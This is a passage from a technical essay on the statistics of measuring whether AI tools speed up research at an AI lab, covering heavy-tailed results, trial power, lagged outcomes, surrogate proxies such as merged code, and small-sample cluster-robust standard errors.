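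Suppose AI tools change nothing except that each team now has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a result worth 10,000 times the average team's output. This doubles the average output of teams with tools. But in a one-year trial with 20 of these teams, the chance of seeing any such result is 0.2%, and in the other 99.8% of trials the data look exactly as they would if the tools did nothing. A test that rarely raises false alarms must therefore almost always miss this speedup, and would miss it even more often if the wins were rarer and larger.

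The theorem does not apply once the analyst assumes something about the tail. The lab could rely on the 100% ceiling, but that assumption alone is too weak. For a group of 20 teams, the simplest 95% interval based only on the ceiling extends 30 percentage points on either side of the average, which is itself around 3%. Assuming that the logarithms follow a bell curve gives far narrower intervals. A trial of 40 teams can barely check whether that is true in the tail, so part of the lab's confidence in any estimated speedup comes from the assumption rather than the data.

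### How many large wins a trial needs

The lab could also ignore small results and count only *large wins*, meaning results big enough to move the lab's overall progress by themselves. The trial would then compare how many large wins each half of the lab produces.

Suppose that tools double a team's rate of large wins. With 20 teams in each group, two-thirds of the wins should then come from the teams with tools, instead of half. The question is the same as whether a coin that should be fair is landing heads two-thirds of the time, and the number of wins needed for 80% power is approximately:

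wins needed = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

Here p is the expected share of wins from the group with tools, which equals the speedup divided by one plus the speedup. At a 2x speedup, p is 0.667 and the formula gives 68 wins. An exact test needs a few more, because a whole number of wins rarely gives a false-positive rate of exactly 5%.

If the lab had six large wins a year before the trial, each half had three. A 2x speedup would raise the half with tools to six a year and the whole lab to nine.

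| True speedup | Share of wins from teams with tools | Wins needed | Wins per year in the trial | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 60% | 194 | 7.5 | 26 |
| 2x | 67% | 68 | 9 | 7.6 |
| 3x | 75% | 29 | 12 | 2.4 |

A 12-month trial at a true 2x speedup would produce about nine wins. One group would need at least eight of them for a significant result, and the group with tools has about a 14% chance of getting that many. The calculation also assumes that every team in a group has the same chance of a win. If a few teams are much more likely to succeed, whichever group happens to include them will get more wins, and the lab will need more than 68 wins. Wins also take months to show up, which lengthens the wait.

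The lab could speed this up by lowering the threshold for a large win. With a tail exponent of 1.5, halving the threshold yields 2.8 times as many wins, about 17 a year before the trial, and 68 wins would then take less than three years. But the trial would measure something less important. AI tools may also have a different effect on smaller wins, and the lower the threshold, the more the lab relies on the effect being the same.

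This is also why the 40-team comparison of logarithms in the previous section looked so much better, with 76% power to detect a 2x speedup after one year. It uses every team's result and assumes that tools multiply them all by the same factor. Small results provide evidence about large ones only if that assumption holds; otherwise, the trial measures the speedup of routine work.

### Choosing what to measure

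The lab has to choose a single figure to compare between the two groups. Five natural candidates are the total of all contributions, the mean of their logarithms (the measure used so far), the median team's contribution, the count of large wins, and the trimmed mean, which drops a fixed number of teams from each end and averages the rest.

In this example, 20 teams work without tools. Eighteen each cut the lab's compute needs by 0.1%, and the other two cut them by 6% and 10%. The table shows the value of each measure, without random variation, for three tools that help in different ways. The trimmed mean drops the best two and the worst two teams, and a large win is a cut of at least 5%.

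| Measure | Tool doubles the 18 small results | Tool turns two more teams into large winners (6% and 10%) | Tool doubles every result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1.1x | 1.9x | 2x |
| Mean of logarithms | 1.9x | 1.5x | 2x |
| Median | 2x | 1x | 2x |
| Trimmed mean | 2x | 8.4x | 2x |
| Count of large wins | 1x | 2x | 1x |

A tool that doubles the small results also doubles the median, but it raises the total by only 10%, from 17.8 to 19.6 percentage points, because the two large wins supply 90% of the total. AI coding agents could plausibly have this effect, since they may help most with routine tuning and debugging and least with deciding what to try. A lab that reported the median would announce a 2x speedup even though its models were improving only about 10% faster.

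The median makes the opposite mistake when a tool produces more large wins. It doesn't change, even though the lab's progress has nearly doubled. The trimmed mean is worst, because dropping the top two teams from each group removes both large wins from the group without tools but only two of the four from the group with them. The remaining teams then average 8.4 times as much with tools as without. Trimming works well when outliers are errors, but here they are most of the output.

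The count of large wins doesn't change when every result doubles, because the small results are still far below the 5% threshold and the two wins were already above it. The lab would also need to set the threshold before the trial, or someone could choose it afterwards to suit the results.

Paying people for the number of wins creates another problem. In many technology companies, a new feature launches if an experiment shows a significant improvement, and the engineers' pay may depend on launches. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that launch bonuses can encourage engineers to test weak features, because some pass by chance. It also finds that a launch bonus can still be part of the best contract. AI tools could make the problem worse by making it easier to test more ideas. If a worthless idea has a 2.5% chance of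 passing, a team that tests 40 such ideas a year will have one false win a year on average, while a team that tests 10 will have one every four years. The lab can guard against this by retesting each apparent win in a new experiment before counting it.

The total is the closest of the five to what the lab cares about, and it is the hardest to measure. Even if the results are lognormal with a standard deviation of 0.8, which makes the variance finite, a comparison of raw averages across 40 teams would detect a true 2x speedup only about half the time. It would do worse with a heavier tail. The median is steadier, but under the same assumptions its minimum detectable speedup is about 2.5x, compared with 2.1x for the mean of the logarithms.

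Taking logarithms still works when the tail is heavier than a lognormal's. If results follow a Pareto distribution with exponent α, their logarithms have a standard deviation of 1/α, which is finite even when the results themselves have no finite mean. An exponent of 1.25 gives a standard deviation of 0.8. The top 10% of teams would then supply 63% of the total, compared with 32% for a lognormal with the same spread. The lab can therefore learn very little from the spread of the logarithms about how much of the total depends on its best few teams.

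Teams with no result remain a problem. Analysts sometimes add a small constant to every result, but the choice of constant affects the answer. A team that goes from zero to 1% appears to improve 11-fold if the constant is 0.1%, and 101-fold if it is 0.01%.

For a lab of this size, the mean of the logarithms is probably the best main measure, provided the lab describes the result as the speedup of a typical team's output. It should also report the number of large wins and the total, with their wide intervals. If the three measures disagree, the tools may be helping routine work and not breakthroughs, or the reverse. They may also disagree by chance, and 40 teams will seldom be enough to tell which. The lab has to choose its main measure before it sees any results, because five measures give it five chances to find a speedup.

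### Why heavy tails favour many small experiments

Heavy tails cause serious problems for a team trial, but in other settings they are a reason to run smaller experiments. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, consider a company with many ideas and a limited number of users to test them on. It can run a few large tests or many small ones, and it then launches the ideas that look good, aiming to maximize their total value.

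If ideas differ only modestly in value, a small test is nearly useless because its result is too noisy to change anyone's mind, so the company should run a few large tests. If the tail is heavy enough, most of the value comes from a few enormous successes, which stand out even in a small test. Larger tests would also find modest improvements, but these add little. In the 2018 version, Azevedo and colleagues put the dividing line at a tail exponent of 3, and Bing's short-run measures are well below it. They calculate that a test with 1 million users would recover 75% of the value of a test with 20 million. According to the later version that the newsletter quotes, testing 20% more ideas with the same number of users would raise Bing's gains by about 17%, if the extra ideas were as good as the existing ones.

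Rare large wins also change the right standard of proof. In the 2019 overview, Azevedo and colleagues calculate that if launching costs nothing, Bing should launch any idea whose measured gain is at least 0.47 standard errors (a p-value of 32%). A small launch cost, equivalent to a 0.01% gain, raises the threshold to 2.39 standard errors. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) similarly find that, if costs are ignored, Netflix should run many more tests and use a looser p-value threshold than 0.05. They modelled the effects of Netflix's ideas with bell curves, so the case for more tests does not always depend on heavy tails.

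This advice is about choosing among ideas. A company that launches 100 features needs the winners to outweigh the losers, but it doesn't need to know how much each feature contributed. A lab that asks how much AI speeds up its research is testing only one idea and needs to estimate the size of the effect. If it used a p-value of 32% as its standard and the tools had no effect, it would still announce a speedup about a third of the time.

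A team trial also differs from Azevedo and colleagues' model in where the heavy tail is. In the model, the true effects of the ideas have a heavy tail, while the noise in each test follows a bell curve because it averages over millions of users, so a large true effect stands out. In a team trial, the tools have one average effect, and the noise has the heavy tail because teams differ enormously whether or not they have tools. A huge result from one team may mean only that the team was lucky or unusually good.

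Splitting a team trial into smaller ones would make a speedup even harder to detect. If the lab divided its 40 teams into ten four-team trials, each of a different AI tool, the formula for the minimum detectable speedup implies that a single trial could reliably detect only a speedup of more than 70x.

The advice could still help the lab make progress. The lab could give its teams more small projects, stop most of them early and put its compute into the few that look exceptional. AI tools would make this easier by reducing the effort needed to try an idea. But if every project used the tools, the lab would have no projects without them to compare against, and a rise in large wins could come from the tools, the larger number of attempts or luck.

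## Long lags and early proxies

Even a lab with many teams has to wait for results, and most early results come from projects that began before the teams had AI tools. The lab can wait for those projects to finish, or it can judge the tools by a *proxy*, an early, easily counted measure, such as merged code, that stands in for the slow final outcome. Either choice can give a wrong estimate of the speedup.

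### How lags dilute a trial

Suppose lags average nine months, and a project under way is equally likely to finish in any month, however long it has already run. Lags then follow an *exponential distribution*, in which a share e^(−t/9) of projects is still unfinished t months after starting. Teams start projects at a steady rate, and AI tools double the output of every project begun after the trial starts but do nothing for older ones. Of the projects that finish t months into the trial, the share begun after the start is 1 − e^(−t/9), which is 28% at three months and 74% at twelve. Averaging this over a trial of T months, with an average lag of L and a true speedup of S, gives:

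share from new projects = 1 − (L/T) × (1 − e^(−T/L))

measured speedup = 1 + (S − 1) × share from new projects

For a 12-month trial, L/T is 0.75 and e^(−12/9) is 0.264, so the share is 1 − 0.75 × 0.736, or 0.45. A true 2x speedup would therefore look like 1.27x after 6 months, 1.45x after 12 and 1.65x after 24. The lab would need a trial of seven and a half years to measure 1.9x.

With the spread assumed earlier, dilution would cut the 40-team trial's chance of detecting a true 2x speedup from 76% to about 30% and raise its minimum detectable speedup from 2.1x to 3.4x. A second year would reduce both the dilution and the noise, lowering the minimum to about 2.2x at the year-to-year correlation of 0.3 used earlier.

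The lab could also count only what arrives in the second year, which would raise the measured speedup to 1.85x but throw away half the results. Counting only projects begun after the start removes the dilution entirely. But only 45% of those projects will have finished by month 12, and they will be the quick ones, which are probably routine.

A third option is to divide the dilution out. If the lab measures 1.45x and knows that the average lag is nine months, it can estimate a true speedup of 2x. The division also makes the uncertainty about 2.2 times as wide, and the estimate depends on having the right lag. An average lag of six months would give 1.8x, and twelve months would give 2.2x.

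Effects build up similarly on online platforms, though usually because users adapt slowly. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. In one example, Google found that the effect of showing more or fewer adverts rises steeply at first and then levels off along an exponential curve. At Pandora, a music service, the effect after a year could be more than double the effect at two months.

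### Results that only arrive sooner

AI tools could also shorten the lag without raising the long-run rate of output. Suppose every project in the example lab takes eight months, and tools cut this to four for new projects, while teams start projects at the same rate as before. Results arrive at the old rate for the first four months. In the next four, the last of the old projects finish alongside the first of the new ones, so twice as many results arrive. After that, the lab returns to its old rate, with each result arriving four months earlier than it would have without the tools.

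The table compares this with tools that double the output of new projects but leave the eight-month lag unchanged. Each figure is the speedup measured over the whole period since the start.

| Months since the start | Tools double output | Tools halve the lag |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0x | 1.0x |
| 8 | 1.0x | 1.5x |
| 12 | 1.33x | 1.33x |
| 24 | 1.67x | 1.17x |
| 60 | 1.87x | 1.07x |

At eight months, tools that add nothing look better than tools that double output, and at twelve months the totals are identical. The lab could tell them apart by the month the extra results arrived, but it would rarely see that pattern clearly with 40 teams and a handful of large wins a year.

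A shorter lag can produce a lasting increase in output. If a team works on one project at a time and finishes each in half the time, it can start the next one sooner and its output doubles. The gain is a one-time shift when something else, such as the supply of compute or good ideas, limits how many projects teams start. Early results can also feed into later projects, so being four months ahead may be worth more than the table suggests.

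### Predicting the late outcome from early measures

Instead of waiting for final outcomes, the lab could predict them from early measures. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that needs two datasets. The trial data record who had the treatment and everyone's early measures. The historical data record early measures and final outcomes, and nobody in them needs to have had the treatment. The analyst uses the historical data to predict the final outcome from the early measures, and this prediction is the *surrogate index*. The analyst then calculates the index for everyone in the trial and compares the averages of the treated and untreated groups.

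The simplest prediction is a weighted sum. Suppose the weights estimated from the lab's past records are 0.6 for the logarithm of a team's promising small-scale results and 0.1 for the logarithm of its merged code. If tools multiply small-scale results by 1.5 and merged code by 3 in the trial, the predicted effect on the logarithm of final output is 0.6 × 0.405 + 0.1 × 1.099 ≈ 0.35, a speedup of about 1.4x.

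Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. In Riverside, researchers had randomly assigned welfare recipients to the programme or to a control group and followed them for nine years, or 36 quarters. The programme raised the average employment rate over those years by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside the long-term Riverside data and estimated the link between early and late outcomes from 13,725 people in three other places.

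The programme raised employment by 11.7 points over the first six quarters, and assuming that this gain would last would have given an estimate nearly twice the true long-term effect. The surrogate index, using six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare data, predicted 6.1 points. With only one quarter of data it predicted 1.1 points, so the method still requires a reasonable wait.

Besides random assignment, the method requires two conditions:

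- *Surrogacy*: the treatment affects the final outcome only through the early measures. Among teams with the same early measures and the same past record, knowing which ones had AI tools would not help to predict final output. The early measures must also not share a hidden cause with the outcome.
- *Comparability*: the same early measures predict the same final outcome in the trial as in the historical data. The historical data must also contain cases like those in the trial.

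A lab with only the two data sets cannot test either condition, because it never sees the treatment and the final outcome together. Athey and colleagues show that if either condition fails and the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the data are consistent with an effect of any size. The analyst can bound the effect only by putting a limit on how badly the condition fails.

The index can also look more precise than it is, because it leaves out the variation that the early measures don't predict. If they explain 20% of the variance in teams' log output, the index has a standard deviation of 0.36 instead of 0.8, and the 40-team trial seems able to detect a speedup as small as 1.4x, instead of 2.1x. But the other 80% of the variance probably includes most of the luck behind large wins. Sigerson and colleagues warn that intervals calculated this way ignore the chance that the conditions are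 false.

### Why AI tools may break both conditions

Early measures such as merged code per researcher miss some of the ways AI tools help or harm research. The tools might lead a team to attempt a harder idea that would produce nothing countable for months. They might also burden colleagues. One participant in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build coding agents, said that individual speed from AI "can slow down the entire project team."

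Surrogacy could fail even if the tools affected progress only through the early measures. Strong teams may write more code and also have better ideas, so the link between code and progress in past records would be stronger than the effect of code alone. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that such hidden common causes make surrogate estimates overstate the long-term effect. Sigerson and colleagues also point out that a permanent change keeps having effects after the early measurement ends. A lab that adopts AI tools will keep using them and replacing them with better ones.

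Comparability is harder still, because the tools change what the early measures mean. Athey and colleagues give the example of an online shop that uses clicks on adverts to predict purchases. If the shop learned the link from informative adverts, it will greatly overestimate the sales from clickbait. A line of code from an AI agent may also be worth less than a line that a researcher took an hour to write. The error grows with the size of the change in the early measure, and AI tools have changed code counts a great deal. If no team in the lab's records ever merged eight times the usual amount of code, the lab has no past cases to compare with a team that does so now.

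Early proxies become less reliable when they are also targets. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that publicly aimed to double its developers' pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. The developers could have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Three other checks suggested that the extra work was real, though none measured what the added code accomplished. Developers took about nine months of using AI to double their pull requests, so even this early measure was slow to show the change.

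The definition of a proxy can also change over time. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI coding, Google's chief executive gave two figures, eighteen months apart, for the share of the company's code that AI generates. The second was three times the first, but neither came with an explanation of how it was measured, so the rise could reflect greater use of AI or a broader definition of AI-generated code.

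Surrogates work well in some settings. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared early predictions at Netflix with results after two months, and the two agreed on statistical significance about 95% of the time. Much of that agreement came from tests in which neither was significant. The index found 65% of the changes that were improvements at two months, and 79% of the changes it marked as improvements were still improvements at that point.

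Netflix had many similar past tests to learn from. The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop generally agreed that an index of early proxies works only for the class of experiment it came from, and that learning one from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as the index has components. An AI lab may never have run even one long trial of AI tools. The experts' usual alternative was the early value of the final outcome, which is often hard to beat. But it does poorly when the outcome is a rare event such as a travel booking, and large research results are even rarer.

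### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's merged code is a useful test case because it sets out every assumption. He uses the Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard economic model in which output is a product of inputs, each raised to a power:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and assumes that AI does not speed up the other work. Eight times as much code then multiplies each researcher's output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If researchers had spent only a third of their time coding, the multiplier would be 2.

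The formula assumes a particular degree to which code can replace other work, so Kwa also tries others. If code and other work are strong complements, researchers with faster tools spend less of their time coding, so an eightfold rise in code requires a large speedup per hour, about 23x in one of his cases. If the two are close substitutes, researchers spend most of their time coding, and a speedup of about 5x per hour is enough. Both cases give nearly the same output per researcher, 2.75x and 2.91x.

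Research also needs compute, which coding agents do not supply. Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which overall progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, a 2.8x speedup per researcher speeds up overall progress by 2.83^0.55, or about 1.8x. Reaching 2x overall would take 3.5x per researcher. In April 2026 Anthropic had stated that AI was well short of doubling its pace of progress. Kwa thinks the two claims differ mainly because one is about researchers and the other is about the whole company's progress.

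This estimate is a surrogate index with a single early measure, merged code. Overall progress rises with merged code to the power 0.275 (0.5 × 0.55), and neither factor comes from records linking Anthropic's code to its progress. The estimate assumes surrogacy, meaning that AI helps progress only through code, and comparability, meaning that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be.

Kwa himself doubts the second assumption. AI may write more lines for the same function. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten open-source developers who worked both with and without AI added about 1.83 times as many lines with it (interval 1.22 to 2.57). Kwa calls the 1.83 figure sketchy, but dividing by it reduces an 8x increase in code to 4.4x. Researchers may also write a lot of barely useful code, such as a diagram of a project's dependencies that nobody would have drawn by hand. Kwa suggests that AI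 could make such code more than 20 times faster to write, with each piece only 5–20% as valuable as normal code.

Nate Rush, who commented on Kwa's draft, gives these doubts more weight. If AI is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of the code has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5x. The last column of the table applies Greenblatt's exponent to each case.

| Assumption about the code | Real increase in code | Output per researcher | Overall progress |
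|---|---|---|---|
| Every line counts fully | 8x | 2.8x | 1.8x |
| AI speeds up low-stakes code more | 8x, but worth less | 2.3–2.7x | 1.6–1.7x |
| The same, discounted for verbosity | 4.4x | 1.8–2.1x | 1.4–1.5x |
| Rush's discounts | 2.5x | 1.6x | 1.3x |

Kwa's central guess is about 2.5x per researcher. He argues that verbosity can't explain most of the recent growth, because code per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level after AI was already writing most of it. AI probably helps with other work too, and a 1.3x speedup there would raise his first estimate from 2.8x to 3.2x. These arguments make some speedup likely but don't settle its size, because changing the share of time spent coding from 30% to 70% moves overall progress from 1.4x to 2.2x before any discount for quality.

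### Narrow progress and broad progress

A proxy can rise without the outcome rising, even if all the code is good. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *narrow* capabilities, which help AI systems improve AI algorithms, from *broad* ones, which make them useful in the wider economy. Narrow capabilities and algorithms can keep improving each other even if broad capabilities lag behind. This could happen if AI improves fastest at tasks that are easy to check, such as making a training program run faster. A lab that tracked its progress on those tasks would measure an acceleration that its customers did not see.

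The same can happen within an algorithm. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Doubling that step's efficiency cuts total compute by 25%, an overall gain of 1.33x. Making the step ten times as efficient gives an overall gain of 1.8x, though a lab that measured only that step would report 10x. Improving that step alone can never give an overall gain of more than 2x. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt, since progress accelerates and then stalls unless AI starts to improve the other step. Their evidence includes an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. In a single run, the agents found improvements quickly, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending.

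They also estimate that for progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute, AI would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for each point it gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and staff reported a 4x gain in productivity. That averages 9% a point, below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4x is very likely too high, but they expect the gain per point to be rising, so an average over the whole period could understate the recent gain per point.

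Better estimates would need data that only the companies have. These are some of the measurements that Cunningham and colleagues ask them to share:

| Measurement requested | What is public now |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train models since 2024 | Uncertain estimates |
| Algorithmic efficiency at several scales of compute | Signs that progress is faster at large scale |
| Research staff by seniority, with engineers separate | Total headcount, growing 2–3x a year |
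| Spending on experiments, by research area and over time | An estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 |
| Spending on running AI models for research | Nothing |
| Total research spending, adjusted for prices | Estimates for a few companies, without a trend |
| Results of AI systems, people and mixed teams on real training problems | Benchmark scores |

The spending figures matter because a lab that hires faster and buys more compute should progress faster with or without AI tools. Cunningham and colleagues also want to know the share of technical advances that AI produces, which is a more direct measure of research progress than the share of code it writes.

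Their most ambitious request is an experiment that gives teams random amounts of labour and compute to measure how well each can replace the other. They acknowledge that it would be expensive and suggest using AI labour in place of people, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. The experiment would also need far more teams than a lab has, for the same reason that 40 teams can rarely show which kind of team gains most from AI tools.

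## Standard errors and t-tests when there are few teams

The earlier power calculations assumed that every team's results vary by the same amount and that each team supplies one figure. Real data may break both assumptions, because AI tools could make a team's results more variable as well as larger, and a lab may have monthly records on 400 researchers instead of 40 yearly totals. Economists usually analyse such data with a *cluster-robust standard error*, which allows any correlation within a cluster, such as a team, and any difference in spread between clusters, provided that the clusters are independent. With few clusters, this standard error tends to be too small, so a tool that does nothing will look effective too often.

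### How the calculation works

Suppose the lab has several measurements from each team. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the average for the teams with tools and the average for the teams without them, and subtract each average from the measurements in its group. Statisticians call the remainders *residuals*.
2. Add up the residuals within each team. If everyone on a team had a good year, their residuals have the same sign and the total is large. If the members' results are unrelated, the residuals mostly cancel.
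3. Square each team's total, add the squares within each group, and divide by the square of the number of measurements in the group.
4. Add the two groups' figures and take the square root.

If each team has only one result, the second step changes nothing, and the formula is:

variance = (sum of squared residuals with tools) / n₁² + (sum of squared residuals without tools) / n₀²

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of teams in the two groups. The estimated variance is too small because each team's result is included in the group average it is compared with, which pulls the average towards that result and shrinks the residual. In a group of n teams, the squared residuals are too small by a fraction 1/n on average, which is 5% for 20 teams and 50% for two. With one team, the residual is always zero because the team's result is the average.

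The standard error is also a noisy estimate when there are few teams. When it is too low by chance, the t-statistic (the estimated effect divided by its standard error) is too high. The usual threshold of 1.96 does not account for this noise. If log output is normally distributed and half the teams have AI tools, the two problems together give a nominal 5% test a true false-positive rate of 10.4% with 12 teams, 7.4% with 24 and 6.4% with 40.

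Standard software scales the variance up slightly and takes the threshold from a t distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of clusters minus one. In this ideal case, these adjustments bring all three rates to within 0.3 percentage points of 5%. But in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) reject the common belief that 50 clusters are always enough. They consider the standard method fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favourable cases and unreliable with 200 in bad ones.

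The choice of cluster can matter more than the correction. The guide examines how minimum wages relate to employment among 1.5 million American teenagers. The t-statistic is −5.3 if the teenagers are treated as independent, but only −1.4, which is not significant, with clustering by state. MacKinnon and colleagues advise never using clusters smaller than the units assigned to treatment, and sometimes using larger ones. If the lab's 40 teams belonged to five departments that each shared code, the lab might have only five independent clusters.

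A lab can check its test's error rate with a *placebo regression*, which Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan proposed in 2004. The lab takes results from a year before any team had AI tools, picks 20 teams at random, pretends that they had the tools and runs its test. After several thousand repetitions, about 5% should show a significant effect. If the share is much higher, the lab should not use the test in a real trial.

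### One huge team, or one treated team

The standard method fails badly when one cluster is much larger than the rest. According to the guide, if half of all observations come from one cluster, the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test rises as the number of other clusters grows, and approaches 50% with 201 clusters. Studies of American corporate law that cluster by state have this problem, because about half of all incorporations are in Delaware.

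A lab would have the same problem if its pretraining team employed 200 of its 400 researchers and the analysis gave every researcher equal weight. The trial's result would then depend mostly on which group that team joined, and adding small teams would not help. The lab could avoid this by using one result per team and weighting all teams equally, but it would then measure the speedup of a typical team rather than of the lab's total output. Very small teams do no harm but add little information, so a lab with five large teams and 15 tiny ones effectively has roughly five clusters.

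The other bad case is a trial in which only one or two teams have AI tools. With one such team out of 40, that team's residual is zero, so the standard error reflects only the variation among the other 39 and is about six times too small. If the tools have no effect, a nominal 5% test still finds a significant one about 75% of the time. Having only one or two teams *without* tools is just as bad, as when a lab gives tools to everyone except two reluctant teams.

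### Corrections for a small number of teams

The *cluster jackknife* leaves out one team at a time. The lab computes the effect 40 times, each time without a different team, and measures how far these estimates fall from the full estimate:

variance = (39/40) × sum of (estimate without one team − full estimate)²

Each team is left out of one of the estimates, so its influence shows up as a change in that estimate. The fraction in front is (G − 1)/G for G teams. This method used to be slow with large clusters, but *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2023) gives a fast way to compute it.

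A second correction reduces the degrees of freedom. Bell and McCaffrey's 2002 method removes the bias from the variance, calculates how noisy the resulting standard error is, and uses the t distribution with matching noise. If two teams have tools, most of the uncertainty comes from their average, and the only evidence about the size of that uncertainty is the gap between those two teams, so the method gives 1.1 degrees of freedom instead of 39.

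The table applies both corrections to the hypothetical lab, assuming that the logarithms follow a bell curve and that the spread is equal in both groups. The middle columns show how often a nominal 5% test with the ordinary threshold of 2.02 detects an effect when the tools have none.

| Teams with tools, out of 40 | Usual standard error | Jackknife | Reduced degrees of freedom | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
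| 20 | 5% | 5% | 38 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 14% | 9% | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 30% | 18% | 1.1 | 10 |
| 1 | 75% | Cannot be computed | None | None |

The jackknife fails for one treated team because leaving that team out leaves no effect to estimate. In an even trial it reduces power only slightly, raising the minimum detectable speedup for 12 teams from 4.2x to 4.4x. Reducing the degrees of freedom doesn't lower power in an even trial of 40 teams, but it lowers power a great deal in a lopsided one. With four treated teams, the minimum detectable speedup rises from 3.4x to about 5x, because the 3.4x figure is based on the assumption that both groups vary equally. With two, the estimate has to be ten standard errors from zero, which a realistic speedup is unlikely to achieve.

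Analysts can also calculate an *effective number of clusters*, which falls when a few clusters have most of the influence. In the minimum wage data on employment, the 51 clusters (the states and Washington, D.C.) are equivalent to about 13. A large gap between the actual and effective numbers is a warning that the standard method may fail.

The *wild cluster bootstrap* replaces the t distribution with one that the analyst simulates from the data:

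1. Fit the model on the assumption that the tools have no effect, and keep the residuals.
2. Toss a coin for each team. On heads, leave its residuals alone. On tails, reverse the sign of all of them.
3. Build an artificial data set from the fitted model and these residuals, and calculate its t-statistic.
4. Repeat this 9,999 times or more. The p-value is the share of artificial t-statistics that are further from zero than the real one.

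Reversing the signs of a whole team's residuals together preserves the correlation among its members. With 12 teams, the coin tosses can produce only 2^12 = 4,096 data sets, so the guide suggests multipliers with six possible values instead of two when there are about 12 teams or fewer.

The guide recommends almost always using the bootstrap, but when few teams have tools, the bootstrap finds too few effects, the opposite error from the other methods. Its first step assumes the tools have no effect, so any real effect stays in the treated teams' residuals. With one treated team, every artificial data set contains a copy of that effect with a plus or minus sign, so the real t-statistic never stands out. The false-positive rate and the power can then both be essentially zero. The 2023 paper's newer versions, which build in the jackknife, perform better in simulations, sometimes much better,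 especially when cluster sizes differ greatly. They still find too few effects when few clusters have the treatment.

These choices can change a study's conclusion. In the minimum wage data, clustering by the nine census regions gives a p-value of 0.013 for the link between minimum wages and being a student. With the same data and estimated effect, the jackknife raises it to 0.028 and the bootstrap to 0.043. A lab using a threshold of 0.02 would announce a result under the first method but not the other two.

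*Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (Pesaran and Xie, 2026) derives an exact formula for the bias in the variance estimate and uses it to correct the estimate. In a trial with treated and untreated clusters, the relative bias of the usual and jackknife variance estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the size of the smaller group. After the correction, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n². As a rough guide, the correction would cut the bias from 5% to 0.25% with 20 teams in the smaller group, and from 25% to 6% with four. The paper also adjusts the degrees of freedom.

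Their simulations compare this test with the wild bootstrap and a 2026 jackknife method by Bruce Hansen, which also reduces the degrees of freedom. No test was best in every setting. The new test generally kept its false-positive rate near 5% and had about as much power as the other two. With two treated clusters the results were less reliable, and adding untreated clusters made little difference. None of the tests had any power with two treated clusters if the treatment helped some clusters much more than others, which is likely for AI tools. With very few treated clusters the corrected variance could be negative.

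A lab might also give AI tools to some teams earlier than others. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) tests a common method for such designs and finds that, with few clusters, its usual standard errors and a simpler bootstrap both reject true nulls far too often. The jackknife does much better, but it can also produce many false positives if few clusters have been treated.

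### A trial with one treated team

Labs often try a new tool with a single team first. *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test* (Lau and Li, 2025) gives a test for this situation, which also arises when one American state changes a law. A single result gives no information about how variable the treated cluster (here, the team) is, so the analyst has to set a limit on that variability instead of estimating it.

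That limit is ρ, the largest plausible ratio between the treated cluster's standard deviation and that of any untreated cluster. The test takes the difference between the treated cluster's estimate and the average of the m untreated ones, and divides it by the standard deviation among the untreated estimates. The result is significant if it exceeds:

threshold = √(ρ² + 1/m) × t

Here t is the usual critical value with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The formula works for many common significance levels and numbers of clusters, and other cases need a short numerical search. The test needs only two untreated clusters. An earlier test by Hagemann needs at least 14 at the two-sided 5% level if the treated cluster may be twice as variable as all but one of the others.

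In the hypothetical lab, 39 teams have no tools and their log output has a standard deviation of 0.8. If ρ is 1, the threshold is 2.05, and the treated team must produce at least 5.2 times as much as a typical team. If ρ is 2, it must produce at least 26 times as much. Even if ρ is 1, the true speedup would have to be about 10x for the lab to detect it 80% of the time.

The lab can also report the largest ρ at which its result stays significant. If the treated team produced 10 times as much as a typical team, this largest ρ would be 1.4. A reader who suspects that the treated team was more than 1.4 times as variable as the others, perhaps because it took on riskier projects, should not accept the result as significant.

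The test also assumes that each cluster's estimate follows a bell curve. Lau and Li justify this by assuming that each cluster has many observations, such as a state's thousands of residents. The assumption is harder to defend for a research team whose yearly output depends on one or two projects, even after taking the logarithm of output.

### When a few results dominate

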